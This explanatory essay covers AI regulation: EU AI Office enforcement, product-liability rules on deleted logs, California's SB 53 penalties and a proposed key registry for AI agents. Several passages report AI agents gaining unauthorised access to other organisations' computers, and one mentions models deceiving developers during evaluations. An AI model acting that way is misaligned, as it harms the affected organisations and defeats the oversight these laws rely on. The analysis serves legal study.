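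Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit evaluating the models had 36 staff, or roughly one for each company.

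The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents during the summer in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers. The OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. No fine was publicly known by early December.

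The AI Office may not have jurisdiction over the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers both cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) likewise presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Commission can answer that its 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but the guidelines don't bind a court, and the exemption is in the Act itself. The lawyers' reading would, oddly, make the law least useful when a developer is testing a model whose abilities nobody yet knows.

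The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over a different group, mainly AI systems built into very large online platforms and those whose provider also made the underlying model. Its officials can enter the providers' premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. They can also order a provider to keep any data they need, and if it ignores a binding demand, they can impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

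An order to keep data helps only if it arrives before the company deletes the data. The European Union gave the AI Office five years to act against a breach, but a company may lawfully delete most logs after six months. An official who learns of a breach two years after it happened may have to prove it without the logs.

### When an injured person asks for deleted logs

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives private individuals some of the leverage that the AI Act gives regulators. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so an AI developer can be liable in the same way as the maker of a faulty ladder. The injured person doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, unless one of the Directive's presumptions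 applies. (Free open-source software is exempt if its authors developed it outside any business.)

Suppose a company starts selling ambulance-dispatch software in January 2028 and runs it on its own servers. In March a woman calls with symptoms of a stroke. The software gives her a low priority, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and she suffers permanent brain damage. She sues the software company and asks for its logs.

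She first has to show that her claim is plausible. A recording of her call, the ambulance's arrival time and a doctor's opinion on the delay might be enough. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, since a raw log may be millions of lines of numbers.

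The company replies that it has deleted the logs. What happens next depends on when it did so.

| What happened to the logs | Her argument | Effect on the burden of proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company deleted them after the court's order | It failed to disclose evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The software never kept any | It broke a mandatory safety requirement | The court presumes a defect; the Directive's preamble gives this example |
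| The company deleted them after four months, before she sued | It broke the AI Act's six-month rule | Unclear, because the company can reply that the software was safe and only the storage was unlawful |
| The company deleted them after eight months, before she sued | The software is too complex for her to prove a defect without them | The court presumes a defect only if she shows that one is likely |

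The last case is the weak point because a company that has followed the six-month rule can say that it had nothing left to disclose. Yet the Directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her lawyer should therefore ask for the logs within weeks of the accident, even if the lawsuit comes much later.

Even if the court presumes a defect, she still has to connect it to her injury. The court can presume that link too if the injury is typical of the defect, as brain damage would be when software wrongly delays an ambulance for a stroke patient. The burden is then on the company, which can try to prove that every ambulance was busy or that the software ranked the call correctly, though the logs it deleted would have been its best evidence of a correct ranking.

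The presumption reduces what a company can gain by destroying damaging evidence. In an illustrative case, a claim is worth €2 million and the logs show a clear mistake, so the company has a 90% chance of losing if it produces them. If deleting the logs cut that chance to 20%, the company would save €1.4 million on average. If the presumption kept the chance at 80%, deletion would save only €200,000. This smaller gain is why the rule can work without the proof of intent that American federal judges require.

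The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover losing a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm, although hiring and credit tools must keep logs. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people get evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based lawsuits, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

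### California's million-dollar maximum

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication and reporting instead of logs. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it.

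*How to Count AIs* notes that a model's deception of its developer can count as such an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Some misbehaviour during tests may therefore go unreported in California too.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of that revenue could reach $12 billion. Even for a developer that barely passes the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a false safety report could cost a company far more in lost customers than in fines. But the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a developer that saves months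 by skipping a safety test.

SB 53 may do more to raise the chance of detection. It bars retaliation against employees who work on safety risks and report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office also has a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels matter more where companies can edit their own logs, because an employee may be the only person who saw the original.

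### A key for every agent

All these laws depend on someone being able to tell whose AI system caused the harm. That is harder with agents that copy themselves, delegate work to other companies' agents and disappear when the task is done. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary".

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the *A-corp*, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. Each A-corp would have a secret master key, and the law would attribute an action to the A-corp only if it was signed with that key or with a *token*, a limited permission derived from it. A public registry would list the owners and the matching public keys.

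For example, an accountant's A-corp might give one agent a token to pay invoices of up to €500. When the agent orders a payment, the bank checks the signature against the registry and refuses anything over the limit. If the agent pays a fraudster €400, investigators can trace the signature to the token, the token to the master key, and the key to the A-corp and the accountant. They don't need to work out whether the agent that paid the invoice is "the same" one that read it. But they can't tell from this trail whether the accountant, the bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

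Under the proposal, the A-corp pays for everything its keys sign, and it could not avoid paying by claiming that one of its agents had exceeded its instructions. This rule is simple and gives the A-corp a strong reason to guard its keys, but it seems harsh when a thief has stolen one. The Binance thieves also produced valid signatures. EU law treats ordinary payments differently. If a thief uses a stolen bank card and PIN, the customer usually loses no more than €50 unless they were grossly negligent, and the bank bears the rest. The electronic record can look the same whether the customer or the thief entered the PIN, so lawmakers cannot use it to decide which rule is fair.

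The A-corp may also be unable to pay. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. If an A-corp with €10,000 causes €2 million of damage, its victims would recover half a percent of their loss. Courts could make the owner pay the rest if the A-corp had too little capital for its activities or was a cover for fraud, and the paper allows for stricter liability if experience shows a need for it. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would be more predictable for victims, because they would not also have to prove that the owner should pay. Someone physically injured in Europe because the agent's software was defective might also be able to sue the developer, regardless of whose key had signed the action.

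Some victims will have no signature to trace. A bank can refuse an agent without a valid token, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to check for one. An agent that breaks into a server, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, has no reason to identify itself. *How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary registration would miss such cases and deals that both sides prefer to keep secret, and concludes that the law should eventually require registration for agents that act in public. Police would still have to find owners who ignored the requirement, and a fraudster could pay someone with no money to register as the owner.
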